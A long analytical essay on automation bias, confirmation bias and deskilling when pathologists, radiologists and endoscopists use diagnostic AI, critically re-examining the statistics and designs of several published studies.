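The researchers interpret the 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect. They point out that people in other experiments moved only about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, although general practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved 54 percent of the way. But how far people usually move is a poor standard for how far they should move. If the errors of the reader and the AI are independent and neither leans high or low, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is:

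best weight for the AI = (reader's typical error)² ÷ [(reader's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the AI and the reader have equal typical errors, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is twice the reader's, the best weight falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2.

Excluding ties, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's in 297 of 531 cases, or 56 percent. A pathologist who couldn't recognise the AI's bad estimates would therefore have been sensible to give its estimates roughly the same weight as their own. A weight of 0.44 doesn't by itself show a bias, because the AI's estimates contained information about the tissue. In the classic demonstrations of anchoring, the number was irrelevant to the question, so any pull towards it was a mistake.

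The difference between 0.74 and 0.30 suggests that readers could partly tell good advice from bad, perhaps by looking at the dots on the cells, though ordinary inconsistency in their estimates could produce some of it. Suppose an image contains 40 percent tumour cells, and a reader who would usually estimate 40 estimates 25 the first time. Two weeks later the AI's estimate is 40, and the reader also gives 40, without looking at the AI's number. The weight of advice is 1, and the case counts as good advice because the first estimate was unusually poor.

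The same problem affects the overall weight of 0.44. The reader and the AI are judging the same tissue, so the AI's estimate can help predict the second reading even if it has no influence on it. The experiment had no control group that read the images twice without AI, which would have shown how large this effect was. The AI probably did influence these readers, given how strongly wrong labels changed diagnoses in the liver study, but the size of that influence is less certain than it appears from the regression.

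### What the 7 percent counts

The most often quoted figure from this experiment is a 7 percent rate of automation bias. To calculate it, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, the participant's first estimate was on the opposite side of 25 percent from the AI's, and the participant then switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these readings and created one in the other 38. These 38 negative consultations are about 7 percent of the 560 readings.

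These switches created nine more errors than they corrected, although the average error in points fell. For example, a reader who goes from 60 to 75 percent when the truth is 80 lowers the average error without changing the decision about sequencing, while a reader who goes from 22 to 28 when the truth is 20 adds only six points of error but now approves an inadequate sample. None of the three papers reports how many readings fell on the correct side of 25 percent with and without AI, so it is unclear whether the AI improved that decision overall.

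The rate looks low because its denominator includes readings in which a negative consultation was impossible, either because the AI was on the correct side of the limit or because the participant was wrong from the start. A better denominator would be the readings in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. The papers don't report that number, but their description of the AI is enough to estimate a rough minimum for the rate. If the AI's highly accurate estimates, about half of the total, all fell on the correct side, it was wrong about the limit on at most about ten images. With 28 readers per image, this gives at most 280 opportunities for a negative consultation, and a rate of at least 14 percent. If the AI was wrong on only four images, the rate was at least 34 percent.

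On the other hand, some of the 38 changes might have happened without AI, because people do not always give the same estimate twice. A partial check would be to count how often participants switched from the correct side of the limit to the wrong side although the AI's estimate was on the correct side. The AI's estimate could hardly have caused those errors, so their frequency would give a rough idea of how often people cross the limit by chance. The researchers have published the participants' answers, but none of the papers reports this count.

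The first paper also describes pathologists as "largely unwilling" to adopt advice that contradicted them, because only 67 readings switched sides of the limit. Whether 67 is few depends on how often the AI and the participant were on opposite sides to begin with. There were 560 readings in all, and in many of them the two must have agreed. If they disagreed in 134, participants switched to the AI's side half of the time.

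### Comparisons with other areas of medicine

Rosbach and colleagues argue that their 7 percent rate fits earlier research. They cite *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), for rates of 6 to 11 percent in several medical fields. They take the similarity as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across settings.

The similarity may well be a coincidence. The studies in that range mostly asked for a choice between fixed options, and few involved images. A rate calculated from all decisions also depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. If the tumour-counting program had been wrong about the limit on twice as many images, the 7 percent might have been nearly 14, even if people were no more likely to accept its errors.

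Another widely quoted figure is that wrong advice from the software increases the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. Rosbach and colleagues take it from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), another systematic review, which attributes it to a meta-analysis by Goddard's group. The increase is relative to people who had no decision support, so if clinicians without support would make a commission error in 20 of 100 cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. This figure can't be used to check the 7 percent because it measures something different.

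The comparison with unsupported clinicians is a strength, because they also make mistakes and change their minds. Such comparisons are fairly rare, and Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. They also found the bias in single tasks where the software's output was hard to verify, whereas earlier human factors research had linked it mainly to multitasking. An estimated tumour percentage seems hard to verify too, since only a cell-by-cell count can settle it.

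### Ten seconds per image

Pathologists often work under time pressure, and the researchers expected the countdown to make automation bias more frequent and more severe. It was no more frequent in their data, which had 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without. But with so few cases, the true rate under time pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate without it.

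The evidence on severity is also weak. In the negative consultations, the final estimates were 19.4 points from the truth on average without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude from this that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test the difference, and the errors varied widely within each group. The standard deviations were 17.4 and 20.7 points. If the cases are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

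√(17.4² ÷ 19 + 20.7² ÷ 19) ≈ 6.2 points

The difference is 8.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to 21. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the same readers and images can appear several times among the 38 cases. A few images on which the AI was badly wrong could also have appeared more often in one group than the other.

There is better evidence that participants relied more on the AI when the countdown was running. Across all 28 people, the average normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference (the first paper gives 0.49 and 0.55). The AI's weight in the regression also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. This is a small change in practice. If the AI's estimate is 20 points from the reader's own, an extra weight of 0.06 moves the final estimate by 1.2 points.

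It may also have been sensible. The software blurred the image after seven and a half seconds, so participants had less chance to form their own view and good reason to give more weight to a second source. The countdown made unaided estimates worse by 1.7 points and aided ones by 0.5, but this difference was far from significant (p = 0.46), so it is weak evidence that AI reduced the effect of the countdown.

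A countdown also differs from the time pressure in a busy laboratory. As the researchers acknowledge, that pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, and pathologists can decide which ones deserve more time. A pathologist with a long list might spend ten seconds on an easy sample and several minutes on one close to the limit, which the experiment did not allow.

### Experience and confidence

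Rosbach and colleagues also examined whether reliance varied with experience and confidence. They sorted participants into four groups by experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate.

| Change | Associated change in normalised weight |
|---|---|
| One step up in experience group | −0.06 |
| One point more confidence in the unaided estimate | −0.03 |
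| One point more confidence in the AI-assisted estimate | +0.08 |

The model predicts that someone with over 15 years of experience would have a weight about 0.18 lower than someone with under 5 years and the same confidence ratings. But only two participants had under 5 years, so it is weak evidence about beginners. The researchers did not measure the effect of experience separately for good and bad advice. If senior pathologists discounted good and bad estimates equally, this would have made them less accurate whenever the AI was right. The researchers warn that experienced readers may make too little use of accurate advice.

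Confidence in the unaided estimate had a borderline effect on reliance (p = 0.050). Confidence in the assisted estimate was more clearly associated with reliance. The researchers suggest that feeling confident may have made participants follow the AI. But participants gave this rating after they had seen the AI's number and submitted their answer, so following the AI may instead have made them feel confident. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 with AI.

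### When the AI shares the reader's mistake

A negative consultation can happen only if the reader starts out right. If the reader starts out wrong, the AI may make a similar mistake, which Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. They cite Rosenbacke's 2024 study of doctors who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and these cases accounted for two-thirds of all the errors. The AI did not necessarily cause these errors, since the doctors had already made them, but it failed to catch them and may have discouraged the doctors from looking again.

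The researchers examined whether pathologists give extra weight to an AI estimate because it supports their own wrong one. They first selected 216 readings in which the pathologist's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the pathologist's final estimate all erred in the same direction, with the final estimate off by more than five points. For each extra point between the AI's estimate and the pathologist's first estimate, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's.

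On its own, this result is no evidence of confirmation bias, because a reader who always gives the AI the same weight would produce it too. If that weight is w, then:

distance from final estimate to AI = (1 − w) × distance from first estimate to AI

A constant weight of 0.39 gives a slope of exactly 0.61, a problem the researchers recognise. Their appendix adds to the doubt, because the slope was still 0.52 in readings where the final estimate was within five points of the truth and there was no false confirmation to explain.

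They therefore added a second analysis of readings in which the reader's first and final estimates were both more than five points off. They compared readings in which the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the reader's first estimate with those in which it was further away.

| | AI close to the reader's first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
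| Weight of the reader's own estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average normalised weight | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that the AI triggers confirmation bias, but chance could easily explain the difference between 0.60 and 0.43, which is 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.18. The estimate for the close group is imprecise partly because the reader's and the AI's numbers are so similar there that the regression can hardly separate their effects.

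The selection of readings could also create such a difference. In the close group, the researchers kept only readings in which the AI was wrong too and all three estimates erred in the same direction. Suppose the truth is 30, the reader first says 40 and the AI says 42. If the reader ends at 41, the reading stays in the analysis. If the reader ends at 31, it drops out because the final estimate is nearly right. The close group therefore loses readers who rejected the AI's wrong estimate. In the other group, the AI was sometimes right, and readers who followed it to the truth dropped out for the same reason.

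The normalised weights are no more helpful, because when the AI's estimate is close to the reader's own, even a random change looks like reliance on the AI. A reader who says 40, sees an AI estimate of 42 and then says 44 by chance gets a normalised weight of 4 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.67, despite having gone past the AI's estimate.

Even if readers do give less weight to AI estimates far from their own, this could be reasonable rather than biased, because a distant estimate is more likely to be a gross error than a nearby one. Agreement between two independent judgments is also a good reason for more confidence. It misleads when both judgments tend to fail on the same images, for example because large tumour cells fill much of the picture and so seem to make up a larger share of the cell count than they do. To isolate confirmation bias, researchers would have to set the advice themselves. They could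 give readers estimates equally far from the truth, some on the same side of it as the reader's first estimate and some on the other, and include readings without advice to measure ordinary inconsistency.

The paper's result on time pressure fits the simpler explanation. The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, but the slope from their first analysis fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, so they concluded that time pressure appeared to weaken the bias. In the formula above, these slopes correspond to constant weights of 0.35 and 0.44. The slope would have fallen in the same way if readers relied somewhat more on every AI estimate under the countdown, and the analysis of all 560 readings had already found that they did.

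## What has been observed where AI is in clinical use

In reader experiments, wrong labels changed diagnoses, but no patient depended on the answers. Studies of AI in routine care involve real patients, but there is seldom an independent correct diagnosis to compare against. These studies therefore show how often diagnoses changed much more reliably than how often they were wrong.

### Changed grades at two Dutch hospitals

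Between January and June 2025, three specialists in urological pathology at two Dutch hospitals used Paige Prostate Suite on biopsies from 130 consecutive cases of suspected prostate cancer (*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection*, 2026). A pathologist read each biopsy entry without AI, the program analysed it, and the pathologist then assessed it again with the program's output. Of the 283 entries, 182 contained tumour.

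The grade with AI differed from the grade without it in 30 of the 182 tumour entries (16.5 percent). The grade moved by one Grade Group in 24 of these and by two in the other six. Eleven of the 30 changes were between Grade Groups 1 and 2, which the paper describes as clinically relevant. In 279 of the 283 entries, the two readings agreed on whether there was any tumour, and the other four involved only Grade Group 1. The pathologists' confidence in their grading rose from "confident" to "high confidence".

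Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the 30 changes were improvements. The study used the unaided reading as its reference standard, so by that standard every change was an error. Yet the paper concludes that AI may make patient management more accurate, which would require the grade given with AI to be the better one. If a pathologist goes from Grade Group 2 to 1 after seeing the program's 1, that could be a correction or a negative consultation, and the study's data would look the same. Higher confidence doesn't settle the question, since it may come simply from agreeing with the program.

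An independent panel could sort the changes. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, two specialists set the reference grades for a different prostate program without seeing its output. The program matched their grades on 57 of 109 cancers and graded too high more often than too low. Regrading 30 disputed entries this way would be a fairly small job.

The 16.5 percent, like the 7 percent in the tumour-cell experiment, is a share of all readings, including those on which the pathologist and the program agreed from the start. It is therefore also not the rate at which pathologists gave way to the program when they disagreed with it.

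### Disagreements that went to a second opinion

A larger English study comes closer to measuring how often pathologists overrule the AI. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes the introduction of Paige Prostate at three National Health Service hospitals from June 2022. Eleven specialist pathologists took part and used AI for 1,049 of the 1,613 cases.

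For 386 patients at two of the hospitals, the pathologist completed a report without AI and locked it before opening the program's output. If the report and the output differed on whether the case was suspicious or on its highest Grade Group, the pathologist had to order further stains or ask a colleague before signing. Differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5 were exempt because they rarely affect the choice of treatment. The rule applied in 142 cases, or 37 percent, and pathologists chose to make the same check in another 16. Pathologists changed 21 reports and kept their original answer in about 137 of the 158 checked cases, or 87 percent.

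Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade, and these affected about 6.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 16.5 percent of tumour entries in the Dutch study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the English study counted only the highest grade for each patient. The compulsory check may also have prevented some hasty changes, but there was no comparison group without it.

The paper lists the grades for every changed case, which makes it possible to see whether the final grade was simply the program's.

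| Final grade | Reports |
|---|---|
| The same as the program's | 9 |
| Between the pathologist's first grade and the program's | 4 |
| In the program's direction, but beyond its grade | 3 |
| Further from the program's grade than the first grade was | 3 |

In two of the last three reports, the pathologist had first chosen Grade Group 3, the program proposed 4, and the final grade was 2. In the other, the pathologist and the program had both chosen 4, and the final grade was 3. The program clearly prompted many of these reviews, but fewer than half of the changed grades matched the program's.

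Some of the changes may therefore be due to the second opinion rather than to AI. When the study's pathologists graded the same cases before it began, their agreement was only 0.63 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. Some grades would also have changed if the hospitals had sent a random third of their cases to a colleague, but the study did not include that comparison.

The study also had no independent reference diagnosis. The colleague who gave the second opinion could see both the first pathologist's answer and the program's, as would often happen in practice. Browning and colleagues nevertheless project that AI could give 3,000 to 5,000 patients a year in the UK an "optimized" report. They count every changed report as an improvement.

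For five of the 386 patients, the change could have affected treatment. One man's cancer was first graded as Grade Group 2, the program proposed 4, and the final grade was 3. His doctors might have offered monitoring for Grade Group 2, but they did not offer it, and surgeons removed his prostate. The program helped to prevent undertreatment if the final grade was right, but he lost a chance to avoid surgery if it was wrong.

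In his case, the removed prostate could help show which grade was right. Six of the patients with changed grades had their prostates removed, so a pathologist could compare each biopsy grade with the grade of the whole tumour. The comparison would be imperfect, since a needle may miss the most aggressive part. Browning and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biopsy grades matched the later surgical grades more closely when pathologists had used the same program, but they left the comparison with surgical grades out of their own study.

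### Readings that were not fully unaided

Both prostate studies treat the first reading as what the pathologist would have done without AI. One English case casts doubt on this. A pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an antibody stain. Knowing the program would analyze the slide next, the pathologist locked the report as benign without the stain. The program flagged the area, further work showed a Grade Group 1 cancer, and the study recorded this as a diagnosis changed with the help of AI.

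Without the program, the pathologist would probably have ordered the stain and found the cancer anyway. Browning and colleagues recognise this and conclude that simply counting cancers "missed" by a human or by AI is too crude. The pathologist also relied on the program before seeing any output, and this form of reliance would be hard to detect in reader experiments.

Pathologists may also be more careful when they know that AI comes next. At one hospital, they reported atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a small area that looks suspicious but does not prove cancer, in 9.2 percent of cases during this part of the study. The figure was 6.0 percent before AI and 3.9 percent later, when pathologists could see the program's output from the start. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have overthought cases to avoid being found wrong, but say the differences may be due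 to chance.

### When the output is visible from the start

In the final part of the study, which covered 604 cases, pathologists at all three hospitals could open the AI output whenever they liked. Compared with the period before AI, the share of cases in which they ordered antibody stains fell from 39 to 24 percent at one hospital, from 26 to 14 percent at another and from 40 to 21 percent at the third. These are savings if the stains would only have confirmed the diagnosis. But a stain is one of the few ways to test a program's label against new evidence, and the study did not check whether any of the omitted stains would have changed a report.

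Eight of the pathologists answered a survey at the end. They rated the program most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing, and all eight agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. In the earlier part of the study, however, 11 of the 54 patients with no flags had a final diagnosis of ASAP or cancer. Nine of the 11 had ASAP, which the program is not trained to classify separately. The other two had cancer, which their pathologists had found before opening the program's output.

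Once the output was visible from the start, the final reports included 451 cancers, and the program had flagged every one. This may be good news, but the study could not have detected the most worrying kind of failure. It judged the program against the final report, so its measure of sensitivity was in effect:

measured sensitivity = reported cancers that the program flagged ÷ all reported cancers

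Suppose the program flags 990 of 1,000 cancers and misses ten. If pathologists find eight of those ten themselves, the measured sensitivity is 990 ÷ 998, or 99.2 percent. If they come to rely on the program and find only four, it rises to 990 ÷ 994, or 99.6 percent. The program would appear more sensitive because pathologists were catching fewer of its mistakes. Nothing in the English data shows that this happened. Only two of 293 cancers in the earlier part were unflagged, so finding none later could easily be chance.

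The overall mix of diagnoses and grades did not change significantly at any of the three hospitals after they introduced AI. This is evidence against a large general shift, but only weak evidence about the accuracy of individual patients' results, because wrong upgrades and wrong downgrades can cancel out.

A smaller Dutch trial also focused on savings. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite the cost of antibody stains, which some laboratories use on every prostate biopsy. According to UroToday's *The CONFIDENT-P Trial* (2023), the researchers planned to enroll 80 patients, enough to detect a 30 percent difference in the use of stains. Browning and colleagues report that the trial found a reduction similar to the one in their own study. A trial of that size could hardly measure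 how often pathologists accept a rare wrong output.

### Five years of reliance in radiology

The English study recorded disagreements in detail during only one stage, so it cannot show whether pathologists check less as they get used to a program. Radiology has a long record of this kind. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a working paper, follows the use of a program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The paper covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in one American hospital system. Hospitals in the system introduced the program at different times between 2019 and 2022, and a little over half of the scans date from after its introduction.

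When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the most suspicious image. Radiologists rejected about 30 percent of these alerts in the first year and about 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3 percent of the scans where the program found none, and this rate hardly changed.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from later results that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped examining them critically. They also mention liability, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert may be harder to defend than one who accepts a false alert.

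The rejection rate alone can't distinguish learning from complacency. Suppose, for example, that 90 of every 100 alerts are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Wrong alerts rejected | Right alerts rejected | All rejections | Radiologists' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9 | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Second year, after learning | 9 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Second year, with more trust in every alert | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |

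Radiologists reject 12 alerts in both versions of the second year. After learning, they still catch nine of the ten wrong alerts. If they instead trust every alert more, they catch only four, and six patients may receive blood thinners they do not need. The total number of mistakes still falls from 22 to 14, because the program in this example is right so often.

### Evidence that would separate learning from complacency

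To tell learning from complacency, researchers need to know which alerts were correct. They could take a random sample of accepted and rejected alerts from each year and have specialists reread the scans without seeing the program's output or the original report. Radiologists who had learned would reject fewer correct alerts but as many wrong ones as before, while those who had become complacent would reject fewer of both.

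The existing data are only suggestive. If radiologists had become complacent, they would also be expected to find fewer of the clots that the program misses. The stable rate of 2 to 3 percent is mild evidence against complacency, though it includes radiologists' own false alarms.

Follow-up scans provide limited further evidence. Some patients whose alert the radiologist had rejected had another scan within 30 days. On that scan, both the radiologist and the program found no clot in 65 percent of these patients and a clot in 31 percent. These percentages imply only about 26 patients. A clot can also form or dissolve between two scans, and doctors are more likely to repeat a scan when a patient is not recovering as expected.

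Changes in the workforce could also explain part of the fall. Radiologists stayed in the data for an average of 1.7 years, which means many of those who read scans in the second year were probably not the ones who had rejected so many alerts in the first. Following the same radiologists would remove this problem.

The program's alerts may have changed too. It flagged about 11 percent of scans on average. If that rate was constant, accepting 88 percent of alerts instead of 70 would have added about two percentage points to the share of scans with a diagnosed clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the share with a diagnosed clot, which ranged from 7 to 14 percent from month to month. That variation could hide a two-point rise, or there may have been no rise because the program was raising fewer false alerts. A yearly count of alerts would help to show which explanation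 is right.

The paper also reports signs that the most sceptical radiologists regained their independence. Those at the 95th percentile rejected about 65 percent of alerts at first, 30 percent by the second year and 50 percent by the fifth. However, the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month and so saw about seven alerts a year. With so few alerts, one or two decisions can move a radiologist from the trusting end of the range to the sceptical end, so the rebound may be noise.

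Pathology laboratories are well placed to run the rereading test because they keep slides and tissue blocks. If a laboratory saved the program's output with each whole-slide image, specialists could later regrade a sample of cases from every year of use and stain more of the tissue. However, prostate pathologists may have less opportunity than radiologists to learn from experience, because a repeat scan can expose a wrong answer within weeks, while a wrong grade may become apparent only after years, if at all.

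### Why harm may go unreported

Harm to patients from pathology AI might appear in device-incident databases such as the FDA's MAUDE, which collects reports of device malfunctions and injuries. Few or no reports would be weak evidence of safety, because several steps must happen before a wrong diagnosis becomes an incident report.

For an AI error to enter the database, someone must first discover it, which may take years if a slow-growing cancer received the wrong grade. That person must then find out what the program showed at the time, which is possible only if the laboratory kept the output. The hospital must also regard the program as part of the cause, which it may not do, because a pathologist signed the diagnosis and could have made the same mistake alone. Finally, someone must report the error. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a wrong diagnosis because a pathologist accepted an AI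 error. If doctors discover 100 of these errors, look up the program's output for 20 and report a quarter of those, the database will contain five cases.

Incident databases also do not record how often hospitals use a device, so even a complete set of reports would not give an incident rate. Published case reports have the same limitation, and doctors are more likely to write up a striking error than a cancer graded one step too high.

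Prospective studies could fill part of the gap, but the English study did not follow patients' outcomes or systematically record technical failures such as downtime. It was also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if researchers had followed all 1,049 patients whose cases pathologists read with AI and found none harmed by it, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 350, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Browning and colleagues put the annual number of prostate biopsies in the UK at 70,000 to 100,000, so that rate would mean 200 to 290 patients harmed each year.

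## Evidence on whether AI use erodes skill

Pathologists may not notice that they are losing skill, and an incident database would not reveal it. The best-known evidence that AI can erode doctors' skill comes from colonoscopy. After clinics in Poland began using AI, experienced specialists found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Researchers in Norway and Japan found no such decline. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of pathologists.

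### What a pathologist's skill consists of

Reading a slide takes several skills. A pathologist has to search the tissue, stop at the few glands that look wrong, and recognise what they show. That recognition depends on having seen many normal and abnormal examples. Pathologists also learn how far to trust their own impressions by comparing them with later results, such as a molecular test or an examination of the whole prostate after surgery. They have to know when a case needs another stain or a colleague's opinion. Sánchez describes diagnostic expertise as the ability to move between rapid recognition and deliberate checking, guided by awareness of one's own reasoning.

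AI takes over some of these skills more than others. A program that outlines suspicious glands does much of the searching, and one that proposes a grade does part of the recognising. The pathologist still decides whether to order a stain, but a tool can affect that decision too, as in the English case where a pathologist skipped a stain because the program would examine the slide next. Pathologists might also become worse at judging their own reliability if they mainly compare themselves with the program.

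Each kind of harm calls for a different comparison. To detect deskilling, researchers would test the same pathologists without AI before and after a long period of use. Trainees have no earlier skill to lose, so to detect never-skilling, researchers would compare trainees who learned with the tool to those who learned without it. Mis-skilling, or learning a tool's errors, would appear in the type of mistake. If a program often labels inflamed glands as cancer, residents who trained with it might do the same on unmarked slides, even if their overall accuracy is normal.

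### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are better protected against bowel cancer. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

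Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four clinics that introduced an AI program in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. After the introduction, the program switched on or off automatically depending on the date, as part of a larger trial. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in roughly the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the program.

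Working without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

The paper's totals make it possible to work out the later rate at each clinic.

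| Clinic | Before AI | After, on AI-free days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The rate fell at every clinic, but mostly at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. Regression to the mean would explain the differences between clinics better than it would explain the fall in the overall average.

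Much of the result depends on Clinic 3. Without it, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 0.6. Removing the clinic with the largest fall would weaken any such result, so this doesn't refute the finding, but the finding needs repeating elsewhere. The fall was also concentrated among the five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while that of the 14 men dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The paper doesn't explain this difference. The women started with a much higher rate, so it may be regression to the mean again.

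### Whether the endoscopists lost skill

The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × chance of finding at least one in such a patient

If 40 percent of the patients had an adenoma before AI, a detection rate of 28.4 percent means that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 71 percent of the patients who had any. If the share of patients with an adenoma stayed the same, the later rate of 22.4 percent means that this figure fell to 56 percent. But the detection rate would have fallen just as much without any loss of skill if only about 32 percent of the later patients had an adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas the endoscopists missed, so the study cannot directly distinguish a loss of skill from a drop in the share of patients with adenomas.

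The patients changed somewhat between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 percent of patients. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

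The number of colonoscopies in the data, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a possible confounder and had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and at least some of the extra ones replaced screening colonoscopies. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, which makes the change in patients the more serious objection.

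In the later period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients examined with AI, which is lower than their rate before they had AI. If the doctors had become worse only when working alone, the rate with AI should have been higher than before, because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such programs raise it by about eight percentage points. A change in the patients or working conditions, or a general decline in attention, would have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

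Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest from these figures that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors who use it become worse at the colonoscopies without AI that serve as the comparison. This would be important if true, but the difference between 25.3 and 22.4 percent could easily be due to chance, and the idea assumes the deskilling that the study was meant to establish.

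Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The study included only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per endoscopist, though it excluded some that they did. A change of habit seems more likely than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

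Whether a doctor has lost skill or is looking less carefully makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses, but it affects how to measure the problem. Pathologists who have stopped searching carefully in routine work may still search carefully when tested on a set of slides, so the test might show that their skill is intact without detecting the change in their routine work.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Delft University of Technology, interpret the Polish study more favourably. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend more to other parts. Endoscopists might, for example, take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. They claim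 that the Polish study shows this "skill reallocation" already happening, but that goes beyond the data, because the study found no improvement in anything else. Endoscopists did find about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.062 and 0.063), so they may mainly have missed less dangerous ones. But that estimate is so imprecise that the rate could have risen or fallen by nearly half.

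In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and say that trials must determine whether the effect is real. They do not discuss workload or patient mix, which the original paper listed among its limitations.

### Results from Norway and Japan

The most direct follow-up is a trial at three Norwegian clinics, which Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with access to AI. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure doesn't require a laboratory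 result, but it depends on the endoscopist's estimate of size.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a decline almost as large as the Polish one.

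The Polish study also measured endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. This is plausible and would fit the idea that the Polish doctors lost attention rather than ability. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps. If they paid little attention to it, their results are weak evidence about doctors who depend on it.

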